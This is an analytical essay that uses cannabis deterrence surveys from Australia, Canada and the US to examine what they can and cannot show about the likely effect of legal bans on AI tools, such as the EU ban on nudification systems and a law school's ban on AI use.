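# Does illegality deter? What cannabis surveys can and cannot tell us about bans on AI capabilities

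## How a ban can change behaviour, and the argument from cannabis to AI

Governments ban an act in the hope that fewer people will do it. Criminologists and economists have long used cannabis to study whether bans work, partly because so many people break cannabis laws and a good number admit it to interviewers. Legislators have now begun to ban particular AI tools, and people arguing about those bans often cite drug law as a precedent.

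At the end of the 1990s, most Australian states and territories prohibited cannabis, yet 44 per cent of males and 35 per cent of females had used it, according to *Does prohibition deter cannabis use?* (Weatherburn and Jones, 2001). Users ran little legal risk. In New South Wales, about 1 user in 280 came before a local court in 1999 charged only with using or possessing cannabis, and about 1 in 24,000 went to prison for that alone. Even so, in a 2001 survey of the state's 18- to 29-year-olds, 29 per cent of those who had never used cannabis agreed that its illegality was one of their reasons.

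### Deterrence

Deterrence means refraining from an act because of the legal penalty one expects for it. The theory goes back to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US National Institute of Justice, describes it as a theory of choice in which people balance the benefits of a crime against its costs. Nagin's *Deterrence* defines three properties of punishment that affect this choice. Certainty is the probability of a legal sanction for someone who commits the offence, severity is how onerous the consequences are, and immediacy is the time between offence and punishment.

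The simplest model ignores speed and multiplies certainty by severity. A person breaks the law if G > p × S, where G is the gain from the act, p is the chance of punishment and S is how bad the punishment would be for that person. Take a cannabis user who would pay $1,000 to stay out of court and knows that the odds in New South Wales are about 1 in 280 a year. The expected legal cost of a year's use is $1,000 ÷ 280, or about $3.60. Doubling the penalty raises that to a little over $7, which is unlikely to deter anyone. *Getting Deterrence Right* (Mears and Stafford, 2025) argues more generally that severity may have almost no effect where certainty is low. Mears and Stafford criticise most research for studying one property alone, usually certainty, when every real punishment has some degree of certainty, severity and speed. In their view, it is still unclear after some 250 years of theory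 under what conditions legal punishment deters.

Doubling p and doubling S have the same effect in the model, but not in practice. Nagin reads the evidence as showing that the certainty of being caught deters far better than the severity of the punishment. One explanation he offers is that people can lose their standing with family, friends and employers when they are arrested, whatever a court later decides.

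Deterrence depends on the risk people believe they face, which is often far from the actual risk. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, argues that legal systems depend heavily on the public overestimating its chances of getting caught. He cites a publicised crackdown on drunk driving in which offences fell at first, then returned to their old level as drivers worked out that the true risk was still low. He also reports one researcher's suggestion that a risk below roughly 30 per cent has little or no influence on behaviour, and a finding that differences in perceived risk explain about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. If those numbers are roughly right, fear of punishment could restrain a cannabis user in New South Wales only if that person greatly overestimated the risk. Some people may have done so, but it seems more likely that most of the abstainers who cited the law meant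 something other than fear of punishment.

### Other ways in which illegality can reduce an act

MacCoun and Caulkins (1997), in *Examining the Behavioral Assumptions of the National Drug Control Strategy*, count seven mechanisms by which drug laws might affect drug use. They object that American policy rested on a view of human nature that covers only three of them: fear of sanctions, price and availability. The seven can be grouped into deterrence and four other routes.

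A person may refrain from an act simply because it is illegal, whatever the chance of punishment. Tyler connects this motive with legitimacy, arguing that people feel a duty to follow rules when they believe the authority is entitled to make them, and that they believe this more readily when it makes and applies its rules fairly. He reports that studies comparing the two motives find that legitimacy influences compliance more than fear of punishment does. These comparisons may overstate the effect of legitimacy, because people who respect the authorities may also differ from others in ways that keep them out of trouble. Tyler adds that the two motives can interfere with each other. A fine can lead people to see breaking a rule as something they can pay for, and some will choose to pay.

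A ban can also change what people think of the act. Someone who takes the law as a sign that cannabis is dangerous or wrong is no longer weighing up the law, and might keep avoiding the drug after a repeal. Kotsko, in *Every law is unenforceable*, defends a law school's ban on AI in coursework on these grounds. He argues that communities make some rules to declare that a thing is wrong, and may do so knowing they will miss many violations. But a ban can also make the drug more attractive. MacCoun and Caulkins include this "forbidden fruit" effect among their seven mechanisms, and MacCoun (1993), in *Drugs and the Law*, had earlier warned that some of the law's effects on drug use are unintended and counterproductive.

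A ban may also change behaviour through other people's disapproval. Kotsko points out that students who have to hide their use of AI cannot talk about it as though it were normal, and may come to feel ashamed of it. It is hard to say how much of this effect is due to the law. Weatherburn and Jones treat the disapproval of friends and family as a reason for abstaining that is unrelated to prohibition, while MacCoun and Caulkins count stigma and informal social control among the ways drug laws work. Either view may be right in a given family, since some parents object to cannabis because it is illegal and others would object anyway. An abstainer who mentions their parents' disapproval may not know whether it depends on the law.

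A ban can also affect use through price and supply, even among people who never think about the law, because it makes a product riskier to sell and harder to find. Weatherburn (2014), in *The pros and cons of prohibiting drugs*, cites a pooled analysis of studies in which a 10 per cent rise in price cut consumption of cannabis by 2 to 3 per cent, and of heroin or cocaine by 5 to 6 per cent. He adds that the time, effort and danger of buying illegally also hold consumption down. But tougher enforcement does not always raise prices. MacCoun and Martin (2008), in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*, note that illicit drug prices in the United States fell sharply during years when the police and courts were trying hard to raise them.

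The supply route is also the one a survey of motives is most likely to miss. Someone who has never been offered cannabis may sincerely say they were never interested, even though the ban is the reason nobody offered it.

### Use under a ban and use without one

Weatherburn and Jones rightly argue that widespread use does not show that a ban has no effect. The effect of a ban is U₀ − U₁, where U₁ is the share of people who do the thing under the ban and U₀ is the share who would do it without one. Prevalence figures supply only U₁. In 1998 about 18 per cent of Australians had used cannabis in the past year. If 18 per cent would also have used it without a ban, the ban had no effect on the number of users. If 27 per cent would have, the ban prevented a third of potential users from using it, even though use was still widespread.

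Counting users also does not fully measure a ban's effect, because lifting the ban might leave the number of users unchanged while existing users took more of the drug. Weatherburn and Jones consider this the more worrying possibility because heavy users run the greater risk of harm. MacCoun and Martin make a similar point with a formula: the total harm from a drug is the number of users, times the amount each consumes, times the average harm per dose. A law could change any one of these without changing the others.

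The same caution applies to bans that look successful. In *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets*, Caulkins (2025) calls it a myth that prohibitions almost always fail. He thinks American alcohol Prohibition probably reduced drinking notably. He adds that people overlook the bans that work because those bans create no troublesome illegal market. For example, the United States prohibits the sale of walk-behind rotary mowers without an automatic cut-off, and the ban has not enriched criminal gangs. But hardly anyone wants a more dangerous mower when shops sell safe ones, so U₀ may have been low to begin with. The example is therefore weak evidence that illegality can deter people from something they are keen to do.

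Studies of punishment often measure something narrower than U₀ − U₁. Nagin illustrates this with two curves that relate the crime rate to the length of prison sentences. Both start at the same crime rate for a sentence of zero and meet again at today's sentence, so today's sentence has the same total effect on either curve. Past that point, one curve keeps falling steadily, while the other flattens out because longer sentences achieve very little. Nagin thinks the flattening curve is closer to the truth. He says that for serious crime only the next increment matters to policy, since nobody proposes to cut the sentence to zero. Legislators considering a new AI ban, by contrast, are choosing between a rule and no rule, so research on slightly harsher or milder penalties for cannabis provides only part of the information they need.

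### Bans on use, bans on supply, and where the model runs

A use ban forbids people to do something, and a supply ban forbids others to make, sell or offer the means of doing it. Cannabis laws have usually banned both use and supply, so the difference is easy to forget. Caulkins gives the example of Singapore, which bans making, importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it.

The law school at the University of California, Berkeley, which Kotsko defends, has a use ban: students may not use AI for most of their schoolwork. *Law School AI Bans Teach Exactly the Wrong Lesson*, published in JURIST, criticises the ban for covering even grammar correction. Individual courses may opt out. Because the ban is a school rule and not a law, the worst a student can face is discipline. The European Union's ban on nudification systems, tools that turn a photograph of a real person into a fake nude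 or sexual image, is mainly a supply ban. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026) in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*.

The distinction matters because people answering cannabis surveys report on their own use. A supply ban applies to companies and website operators, whose reasons for obeying may be very different from a 20-year-old's reasons for turning down a joint. The ordinary user of the tool may be breaking no law, and notices the ban only when a site no longer loads or a service costs more.

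It also matters where an AI model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can log users' requests and refuse them. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, switched users to an older model when their activity appeared harmful, as the technology writer Mike Masnick described in June 2026. That same month, Anthropic cut off all access to Fable 5 after the US government placed export controls on it. A drug dealer has no such control over a product after selling it. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it in private. Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, cannot see what people generate on their home computers or recall the copies. The certainty of detection can therefore be very high for one AI system and close to nil for another under the same law.

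### The argument in three premises

Anyone who reasons from cannabis surveys to AI bans relies on something like the following:

1. What people say about illegality shows what illegality does to their conduct.
2. What illegality does to cannabis use, it does to other acts.
3. AI bans resemble cannabis laws in detection, enforcement, motives and targets.

Premise 2 must have limits. Nagin picks out five studies of the threat of imprisonment as convincing, and their results differ widely. The imminent prospect of a short jail term gave people a powerful incentive to pay fines they owed. Under California's "three strikes" law, people who faced a drastic sentence for their next serious conviction had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than a comparable group. Longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and two studies of young people reaching the age for adult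 courts found no convincing effect either. These studies test heavier punishment, not illegality itself, but if the response to prison varies this much from one act to another, the response to a ban probably varies too. So the argument needs premise 3: the cannabis result carries over only as far as the AI case is similar in the respects that matter.

People can draw opposite conclusions from the argument, depending on which fact about cannabis they start from. Those who start from the number of users conclude that people will ignore AI bans. Critics of a general halt to AI development sometimes point out that decades of enforcement have not ended the trade in cocaine or heroin. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes Matthew Barnett, who reaches a similar view without mentioning drugs. He thinks an indefinite pause would probably require "a worldwide police state", since it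 would otherwise fail in the long run. The essay replies that we should give more weight to a duller outcome, in which regulation stifles a single field and the rest of society carries on as before. Kotsko counters this kind of pessimism by observing that every law has some violators, and nobody proposes to legalise drunk driving for that reason.

Some people look at those who abstain from cannabis and conclude that illegality alone will stop a useful share of people, even where the police can do little. A similar argument applies to AI research, because scientists want to publish and to think of their work as respectable. A ban might therefore slow them down even if they could evade it.

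The pessimists hardly need premise 1, since they go by what people do, but they have to assume that use would be about the same without the ban. The optimists depend almost entirely on premise 1, because they assume that a reason abstainers agree with is the reason they abstain. They also need to say what share of would-be violators a ban must deter to be useful. If three in ten of the people who would have made a fake nude of a classmate decide against it, many classmates are better off. But if one violator can do the damage, as with a cyberattack on a power grid, a ban that stops three in ten leaves most of the danger in place.

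## Illegality as a stated reason for not using cannabis

The first premise is that people's answers about illegality show how it affects their conduct. Most of the support for it comes from surveys in which non-users say why they don't use cannabis. The 2001 survey by Weatherburn and Jones is a good test of the premise because its interviewers treated illegality and fear of the police as separate reasons, and then asked the same people what they would do if cannabis were legal.

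### The New South Wales survey of 2001

The market research company AC Nielsen telephoned households in New South Wales over five weekends between March and May 2001. The cannabis questions came at the end of an omnibus survey, which combines questions from several organisations. In total, 8,538 people declined or broke off, while 2,411 finished. Most of those who declined had probably not heard that cannabis would come up. Of the people who finished, 598 were aged 18 to 29, and 579 of these completed the cannabis questions. Quotas kept the sample in line with the state's population by age, sex and location, but nobody knows how the people who declined or broke off would have answered.

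The respondents also reported less cannabis use than expected. In total, 52 per cent said they had tried it, compared with 64 per cent of people in their twenties in the national drug survey, where respondents wrote their answers in a sealed section of a questionnaire. Weatherburn and Jones suspect that some users avoided the interview and that others lied to a stranger on the telephone. Lying would distort the stated reasons more than avoiding the interview would, because users who denied ever having tried cannabis then had to explain why not. If denials accounted for the whole gap, about a quarter of the 276 "never-users" were users who invented a reason. The real share is probably smaller, since refusals and the slightly different age range must account for some of the gap.

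Interviewers read out ten possible reasons in varying order, and people who had never used cannabis answered yes or no to each. People who had used it, but not in the past 12 months, heard almost the same list. Seven of the ten reasons concern the law or its enforcement: illegality, fear of the police, fear of gaol, cost, difficulty obtaining cannabis, and drug testing at work and in sport.

| Reason | Never used (276 people) | Used, but not in the past 12 months (148 people) |
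|---|---|---|
| Don't think they would like it / tried it and didn't like it | 47% | 52% |
| Worried about their health | 41% | 25% |
| Cannabis is illegal | 29% | 19% |
| Friends and family wouldn't like it | 21% | 16% |
| Drug testing at work | 13% | 3% |
| Afraid the police will catch them | 10% | 5% |
| Afraid of going to gaol if caught | 10% | 4% |
| Too expensive | 7% | 5% |
| Too difficult to get hold of | 5% | 1% |
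| Drug testing in their sport | 4% | 0% |
| Other | 12% | 16% |

The columns add up to far more than 100 per cent because people could agree with several reasons. Never-users gave about two each, and past users about one and a half. People who rejected all ten could give a reason of their own. None of them named the law as their main reason, and their most common answer was that they had never been interested or no longer were. This is weaker evidence against the law's influence than it sounds, because anyone who cared about the law had already been given several chances to say yes.

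American teenagers rank their reasons similarly. *Saying No to Marijuana* draws on surveys of 82,106 high school seniors between 1977 and 2005. More than 60 per cent of those who did not intend to use marijuana in the coming year cited physical or psychological damage, or not wanting to get high. Fewer than 25 per cent cited expense or availability.

### Why more people cited illegality than fear of the police

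Nearly three times as many never-users cited illegality as cited fear of the police. The people who feared being caught were probably largely the same people who feared gaol, because nobody is gaoled without being caught first. If the two groups overlap completely, at least 19 per cent of never-users cited illegality without citing either fear. If they do not overlap, the minimum falls to 9 per cent.

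The most obvious explanation for the gap is that people obey the law because it is the law, which fits the very low rate of prosecution, but other explanations are possible.

The wording may have affected the answers. "Cannabis is illegal" is a true statement, so some people may have said yes to it even if it wasn't their reason for not using cannabis. The items about the police and gaol both began "You are afraid", and a young man may not want to admit fear to an interviewer.

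Some people also tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. But those who said yes to everything can account for at most 4 of the 29 percentage points in the gap, because only 4 per cent said yes to drug testing in sport.

A more serious possibility is that people said "because it's illegal" because that answer is respectable, easy to give a stranger and unlikely to prompt further questions. Australia's national drug survey has the same problem. *Illicit Drug Use in Australia*, a summary of the 2019 results by the Emmanuel Centre, a Catholic organisation in Perth, warns that people explaining why they take drugs may choose an answer they consider socially acceptable. In that survey, 32 per cent of people who had never used any illicit drug said they were worried about the legal consequences and did not want to break the law, compared with 29 per cent in 2001. This answer combines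 deterrence with obedience, so it does not show how common each is.

Finally, some people may fear a penalty that was not on the list. Weatherburn and Jones note that a cannabis user who is convicted can lose a job or earn less later. Someone who avoids cannabis to keep a clean record, but does not particularly fear the police or prison, could express this only by agreeing that cannabis is illegal, even though this would be deterrence. That 13 per cent cited drug testing at work suggests that young people did think about their jobs. But it is doubtful whether workplace testing should count as an effect of prohibition, because an employer can test a driver for a legal drug too.

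The format of the question also makes a large difference. *Weeding through the haze* surveyed Americans with Parkinson's disease and let 803 non-users choose up to three reasons. About 60 per cent chose the lack of evidence that cannabis works, while legality came up only in the written comments of people who had ticked "other". *Attitudes of Patients with Non-Psychotic Mental Disorders Towards Cannabis After Its Legalization* (Specka, Rabl and colleagues, 2026) asked German psychiatric patients for their single main reason, without offering a list. Before the country legalised cannabis, 11 per cent named illegality or its consequences. These patients differ from young Australians in many ways, but some of the 29 per cent would probably not have mentioned the law if nobody had suggested it to them.

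### Cited reasons and decisive reasons

A reason is cited if a person agrees that it is among their reasons for not doing something, and decisive if the person would have acted differently without it. Suppose a student dislikes smoke, worries about her lungs and believes people should obey the law. She can truthfully cite all three as reasons for not smoking cannabis, but illegality is not decisive for her because she would be just as unwilling to smoke it after legalisation.

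The last question in the 2001 survey is a check on these stated reasons. Interviewers asked everyone whether they would use cannabis more frequently if it were legal, and the possible answers were "definitely would", "probably would", "probably wouldn't" and "definitely wouldn't". Weatherburn and Jones count everyone who didn't answer "definitely wouldn't" as someone who "would consider" using more. Even with the "probably wouldn't" answers included, only 16 per cent of never-users would consider it.

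About 80 never-users cited illegality, and 42 never-users would consider using cannabis if it were legal. Even if all 42 were among the 80, 38 cited illegality without saying they might use cannabis if it were legal. Thirteen never-users gave no usable answer to the question about legal cannabis, so at least 25 of the 80 must have ruled out using it even if it were legal. By their own account, illegality was not decisive for those 25.

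The real number is probably much higher. Weatherburn and Jones do not report how many of the 42 said "probably wouldn't", but in the whole sample about 23 people said they definitely would use more, 57 said they probably would and 108 said they probably wouldn't. If the 42 divided in the same proportions, about 18 expected to use cannabis if it became legal. That is 7 per cent of never-users, or roughly a quarter of the share who cited illegality.

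The headline figure for the whole sample also depends on whether "probably wouldn't" is counted. About 14 per cent said they definitely or probably would use more, and adding those who said they probably wouldn't raises the figure to about 33 per cent. The lower figure better summarises what people expected to do, since someone who says "probably wouldn't" is predicting no change. The higher figure is a reasonable estimate of how many had not ruled out using more. Neither figure measures behaviour, and later surveys of intentions have the same limitation.

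Comparing past users with never-users gives another reason to doubt that the reasons people cite are the ones that decide their behaviour. Past users cited illegality less often than never-users did (19 per cent against 29 per cent), yet they were about twice as likely to consider using more if the law changed (33 per cent against 16 per cent). If citing illegality were a good guide to its effect, one would expect the opposite. Presumably many never-users have little wish to use cannabis, so they find it easy to agree with a law against it.

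Current users were the most responsive group, and 66 per cent would consider using more. The share rose with current use, from 45 per cent of those who had used once or twice in the past year to 91 per cent of those who used at least weekly. Because they used cannabis, these people were not asked for reasons for abstaining. Their answers suggest that the law may do more to limit how much users take than to keep others from starting. However, the weekly group contained only 43 people, and the 91 per cent again includes those who said they probably wouldn't use more.

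Stated reasons for not using marijuana can also weaken over time. For *Passing on Pot* (2018), Martz, Schulenberg and colleagues asked American high school seniors who intended not to use marijuana for their reasons, and surveyed them again a year later. A university summary of the same name, published by HECAOD, reports that 1 in 5 of those who had not used marijuana in high school had tried it by then. Marijuana was still illegal for these students, but many had left home for college, where it may have been easier to find and harder to refuse.

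Some people cite the law even though it makes no difference to them, but illegality can also be decisive for people who never mention it. In the interviews with young Swedes reported in *Attitudes to Cannabis Use and Public Prevention Information Among Young Adults*, most named the ban as a prominent reason to abstain and took cannabis's illegality as a sign that it is dangerous. An Australian who had drawn the same conclusion might well have told the interviewer that she was worried about her health, so some of the 41 per cent who cited health may owe their worry to the law. Because both errors are possible, the 29 per cent is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of never-users whom illegality kept from using cannabis.

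### Opposite headlines from the same table

When the survey came out in August 2001, the NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research (2001) said that the prohibitions "do deter people from using the drug". Its director, Don Weatherburn, said that prohibition was more effective in limiting consumption than many researchers had realised. NORML, an American group that campaigns to reform marijuana laws, reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Pot Prohibition Not Strong Deterrent, Study Says* opened by saying that criminal laws do little to deter use, and that people abstain mainly because of personal preference and health.

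Both organisations quoted the table of reasons accurately. The bureau emphasised that 29 per cent of never-users and 19 per cent of past users cited illegality. NORML emphasised that illegality came only third, and that just 10 per cent of never-users cited getting caught.

The disagreement is partly about what "deter" means. The bureau used it for any abstention that results from the law. In the strict sense, which requires fear of a penalty, NORML's headline describes the answers better. The bureau came close to conceding this when it added that fear of arrest or imprisonment did not seem to be a major factor in decisions to stop. Weatherburn even said there was little sign that arresting and imprisoning users was necessary to get the most out of the law.

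The table cannot settle the rest of the disagreement, because it shows which reasons people cited and not which were decisive. NORML was wrong to infer from illegality's third place that the law has little effect. The third most common reason could still be decisive for many people. The most common, expecting to dislike cannabis, could be decisive for hardly anyone if those who cite it would avoid the drug on health grounds anyway. The bureau also inferred too much, in the opposite direction, when it described illegality as "their reason" for the 29 per cent, as if they had given no other.

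The bureau also counted the answers to the last question in two different ways. It reported that 14 per cent of the sample definitely or probably would use more cannabis if it were legal, and that 91 per cent of weekly users said they would use more. Only the second figure includes people who said they probably wouldn't, so comparing the two makes weekly users look more than six times as responsive as the whole sample. If those people are included in both, the figures are 91 and 33 per cent, and weekly users are a little under three times as responsive.

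The 2001 release called concern about illegality a major factor in deterring young people. The researchers' later paper, *Prohibition and Cannabis Use in Australia* (Weatherburn, Jones and Donnelly, 2003), described the result more cautiously. It concluded that illegality limits use but "is not a major factor" in decisions to use cannabis or to stop. This wording fits the answers better. The paper still argued that prohibition appears to limit consumption among existing users, especially weekly ones.

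### What current users said would make them stop

The first survey had no questions about how users would respond to punishment, so the bureau commissioned another. *Reducing Cannabis Consumption* (Jones and Weatherburn, 2001) reports telephone interviews in June 2001 with 999 people aged 18 to 29, of whom 223 had used cannabis in the past year. Interviewers asked these users what they would do in six situations.

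| Situation | Would stop | Would use less |
|---|---|---|
| Imprisoned for cannabis | 64% | 8% |
| Drug testing introduced at work | 62% | 7% |
| Arrested for cannabis | 41% | 17% |
| Price doubled | 32% | 27% |
| Cannabis harder to get | 26% | 23% |
| Thought cannabis was bad for their health | 20% | 24% |

These answers can be consistent with the earlier finding that few people cited fear of arrest, because the users were imagining that an arrest had already happened, when in reality they faced a small chance of one. A penalty can change the conduct of the few people who receive it and still frighten hardly anyone else. Even so, about four in ten said an arrest would make no difference to their use.

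In these answers, workplace testing deterred almost as well as prison, although failing a test is much milder than going to prison. The likely reason is that a workplace test would probably catch a regular user, which fits the view that certainty of punishment deters better than severity. But losing a job is also a severe penalty, so the comparison doesn't clearly separate the two.

People who used cannabis at least weekly were less likely to say that punishment would make them stop or cut down. Half said they would do so if arrested, compared with 64 per cent of less frequent users. For imprisonment, the figures were 64 and 78 per cent. Among people who had used for five years or more, 53 per cent said they would stop or cut down after an arrest, compared with 72 per cent of newer users. Weekly users were also the group most willing to use more if cannabis were legal. The two findings are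 compatible, because a person who badly wants more of a drug may respond strongly to easier access and weakly to threats.

Of the users, 31 per cent said they would drink more alcohol if cannabis became too expensive or too hard to find, 23 per cent would smoke more tobacco and 8 per cent would switch to other illicit drugs. Among weekly users, 37 per cent would smoke more tobacco, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This is displacement, a shift to another product or supplier after the first becomes unavailable. Because of it, a fall in cannabis use might overstate the benefit to health.

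Jones and Weatherburn favoured spending more on treatment than on enforcement for frequent users. Just over half of those who used cannabis daily or several times a week said they would try treatment, compared with 35 per cent of those who used it once a week or less. Jones and Weatherburn warned that stated intentions are not an infallible guide to behaviour. This applies to answers about treatment as much as to answers about arrest, because it is easy to tell an interviewer that one would seek help.

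### Patients who want cannabis

Many young never-users did not want to try cannabis, so there was little for the law to deter. People with a painful illness may want it much more. *Medicinal Cannabis for Inflammatory Bowel Disease* (Benson, Abelev and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2019 online survey of 838 Australians with bowel disease. Among those who did not use cannabis for their illness, 48 per cent cited concern about its illegality, compared with 29 per cent of never-users in 2001. Another 35 per cent cited concern about roadside drug tests, and 32 per cent about their job or social life. Yet 94 per cent of non-users were willing to try medicinal cannabis.

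Illegality could well have been decisive for many of these patients, because they evidently wanted to use the drug, but the survey does not establish how many. Most respondents had found it through Facebook, and Benson and colleagues suspect that it attracted people already interested in cannabis. Patients willing to try medicinal cannabis would also not necessarily buy the street drug if the police stopped enforcing the law. They may want a doctor's advice and a product of known strength, and legalising recreational use guarantees neither.

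Difficulty getting cannabis also mattered much more to the patients than to the young people surveyed in 2001. Among non-users, 37 per cent cited difficulty in buying or getting it. Among the 60 people who had used it for their illness and stopped, this was the most common reason, at 30 per cent, ahead of illegality at 19 per cent. In the 2001 survey, only 5 per cent of never-users and 1 per cent of past users called cannabis too difficult to get, possibly because people who do not want a drug have no reason to find out how hard it is to buy.

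Australia had a legal route to medicinal cannabis by then, but a narrow one. Regulators had approved it for bowel disease only 28 times, out of more than 14,300 approvals for all conditions. The survey included 152 patients who were using cannabis. Almost half of those who named a source bought from recreational dealers, and only three people in the whole survey had obtained it legally. Half of the current users also took cannabis recreationally, so some may have been used to breaking the law before they had a medical reason to.

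Illegality mattered less to a small group of pregnant women in Kentucky. Blair, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Cannabis use patterns, motivations, and reasons for abstinence in pregnancy*, surveyed 59 women who had used cannabis at least once while pregnant, most often for nausea. Possession was illegal in the state, and a state rule classed drug use in pregnancy as child abuse and required staff to report newborns who tested positive. Of the 23 women who had not used cannabis in the past 30 days, 20 cited the effects on the baby or the pregnancy, and two cited illegality. The sample is tiny, and it excludes any woman whom the law deterred from using cannabis at all during pregnancy. It does show that women can stop using an illegal drug for reasons almost unrelated to the law, even when the legal risks are high.

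Other patients worried about the law but used cannabis anyway. *Survey of Australians using cannabis for medical purposes* (Swift, Gates and Dillon, 2005) drew on anonymous questionnaires from 128 people, most of whom had heard about the study in the media. Some 76 per cent were concerned about the illegality of their use, 60 per cent feared arrest, and 27 per cent said they had been arrested, cautioned or convicted over their medical use. Even so, 85 per cent were still using cannabis, and most of the 128 used it daily or almost daily.

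Fear of arrest was six times as common among these users as among the never-users of 2001, of whom 10 per cent gave fear of the police as a reason for abstaining. The questions were different, so the ratio means little, but the direction makes sense because people who break the law every day have more reason to fear the police than people who never use cannabis. The number of people who worry about a law therefore does not show how many it deters, since deterrence requires that the worry change what someone does.

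Swift and colleagues could not measure how many patients the law had deterred, because only people who had used cannabis could take part. Of the 19 participants who had stopped using it, seven gave illegality as a main reason, seven gave cost, and nine said they could not get a regular supply.

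## What people say they would do if cannabis were legal

Researchers can also ask people what they would do if the law were different, as the last question in the 2001 survey did. The answers are stated intentions, and they come closer than a list of motives to showing which reasons are decisive. Unlike prevalence figures, they also provide an estimate of U₀, the share of people who would use cannabis without a ban.

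The estimate assumes that respondents know the present law, all picture the same new law, and can predict their own behaviour.

Most people know the present law. EKOS Research Associates' *Baseline Survey on Awareness, Knowledge and Behaviour* (2016), which Health Canada commissioned two years before the country legalised cannabis, found that 86 per cent of Canadians, and 80 per cent of 13- to 18-year-olds, knew that having, using or selling it for non-medical purposes was illegal. The ignorance of the rest probably affects the estimate little. An abstainer who wrongly believes that cannabis is already legal is not abstaining because of the law, and will rightly say that legalisation would not change their behaviour. It is much less certain that respondents picture the same new law or can predict what they would do under it.

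### The Australian household survey

Every few years the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) surveys more than 20,000 people about drugs. It asks them, "If Marijuana/Cannabis were legal to use, would you…?", as quoted in *Trends in cannabis use intention around the period of cannabis legalisation* by Chiu, Chan and colleagues. People can answer that they would "not use it, even if it were legal and available", would try it, would use it more often, less often or as often as now, or don't know.

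AIHW's *Australia’s attitudes and perceptions towards drugs by region* reports that in 2019, 78 per cent of Australians aged 14 and over said they would still not use cannabis if it were legal, and 9.5 per cent said they would try it. *More Australians back legalising cannabis*, in The Conversation, notes that only 3 per cent said they would use more than they already did. But that is a share of everyone surveyed, and most Australians do not use cannabis. When AIHW next ran the survey, in 2022–2023, about 11.5 per cent had used it in the past year. If the 3 per cent were all current users, they made up roughly a quarter of users.

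Weatherburn, the former director of the New South Wales crime bureau, later analysed the national data at the National Drug and Alcohol Research Centre (NDARC). According to NDARC's 2021 press release, *Increase in cannabis consumption likely if decriminalised in Australia*, he estimated that 4.2 per cent of the population had never tried cannabis but would try it if it were legal, and that 2.6 per cent would probably use more. The first figure is well below the 9.5 per cent who chose "try it" in 2019. Differences between survey years may explain some of the gap, and another likely reason is that some people who choose "try it" have used cannabis before.

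Weatherburn said that the findings "clearly conflict with the popular view" that legalisation would not increase consumption. That is too strong, because the findings show only what people expect to do. His warning that small percentages can matter is better supported. A small rise in the number of heavy users could add a lot to the demand for treatment, and the people most likely to use more included the young and those in psychological distress.

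Younger people are much more interested. In *How Many More Young Australians Say That They Would Use Cannabis*, Leung, Chiu and colleagues analysed responses from 3,052 people aged 12 to 25 in the 2016 survey. Seventeen per cent of adolescents and 32 per cent of young adults said they would try or use cannabis if it were legal.

These two percentages include existing users who expect to carry on as before, so they do not measure the share of young people whom the law holds back. The 32 per cent consists of 15 per cent who would try cannabis and 17 per cent who would use it, and most of the second group were apparently using it already. Leung and colleagues' estimate of new users includes 238,000 young adults who would try cannabis but only 12,000 who would use it. Among adolescents the split was 13 per cent and 4 per cent, so most of those who would try or use it would be new users. The estimates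 for both age groups add up to about 460,000 new users.

The phrase "legal and available" causes a different problem. The AIHW found that in 2022–2023 only 25 per cent of Australians had been offered cannabis or had the opportunity to use it in the previous 12 months. For the other 75 per cent, the question changes both the law and their access to cannabis. A woman who says she would try it may have no objection to breaking the law but not know anyone who sells the drug. Her answer would then be evidence that the ban reduces use by limiting supply, but not that it deters people or that people obey the law for its own sake.

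### Canada on the way to legalisation

Canadians faced a less hypothetical question, because their government had already promised to legalise cannabis. In May and June 2016, EKOS Research Associates surveyed 2,201 people aged 13 and over, online and by telephone. EKOS asked those who had not used marijuana in the past 12 months, "When legalized in Canada how likely would you be to use/try marijuana?" About 85 per cent said not very likely or not at all likely, 8 per cent said moderately likely, and 6 per cent said likely or very likely.

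In the whole sample, 58 per cent had used marijuana at some time and 22 per cent in the past year, so nearly half of the people who answered this question were past users. For them, the question was about using it again. It would therefore be wrong to say that 85 per cent of non-users were unlikely to start.

The 6 per cent who thought they were likely to use cannabis amount to about 5 per cent of the population, or about 11 per cent with those who said "moderately likely" included. This range is close to the Australian figures, but the match may be partly luck. A single question about whether someone would "use/try" marijuana does not distinguish one puff at a party from a daily habit. Only 20 per cent of the people the company approached took part, and 46 per cent of those who did had been to university, twice the share in the population.

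Age made little difference. Among the 13- to 18-year-olds, 9 per cent thought it likely that they would use marijuana, compared with 8 per cent of young adults and 4 per cent of parents with teenage children. Leung and colleagues found far more interest among young Australians in the same year. Canadian teenagers may have been more cautious, but the survey method may also have made them seem so. EKOS Research Associates needed a parent's consent to interview anyone under 16, and teenagers whose parents had just agreed to a survey about marijuana had a good reason to show no interest in it.

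Ipsos (2018) polled Canadians again in October 2018, the month of legalisation. Most of the 79 per cent who did not use cannabis said they still would not use it. Among current users, 84 per cent expected to use about the same amount, 13 per cent more and 1 per cent less.

That 13 per cent is far below the 66 per cent of current users in New South Wales who were counted in a 2001 survey as willing to consider using more. Some of the difference arises because the Australian figure includes people who said they probably wouldn't. The answer options probably mattered too. Ipsos let users say "about the same", an easy answer for anyone without a definite plan, whereas the New South Wales interviewers asked only how likely people were to use more. Also, 43 per cent of the Canadian users already took cannabis every day, so they had less room to increase.

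### Asking teenagers about a law for adults

American high school seniors have also been asked what they would do if marijuana were legal, in Monitoring the Future, the long-running school survey behind *Saying No to Marijuana*. *The Effect of Marijuana Legalization on Anticipated Use* (Arazan, Costelloe and Hall, 2015) uses such expectations to test deterrence theory, looking at how far current abstainers might use marijuana after legalisation. The reasoning is that if the threat of punishment restrains abstainers, some of them should expect to start once the threat has gone.

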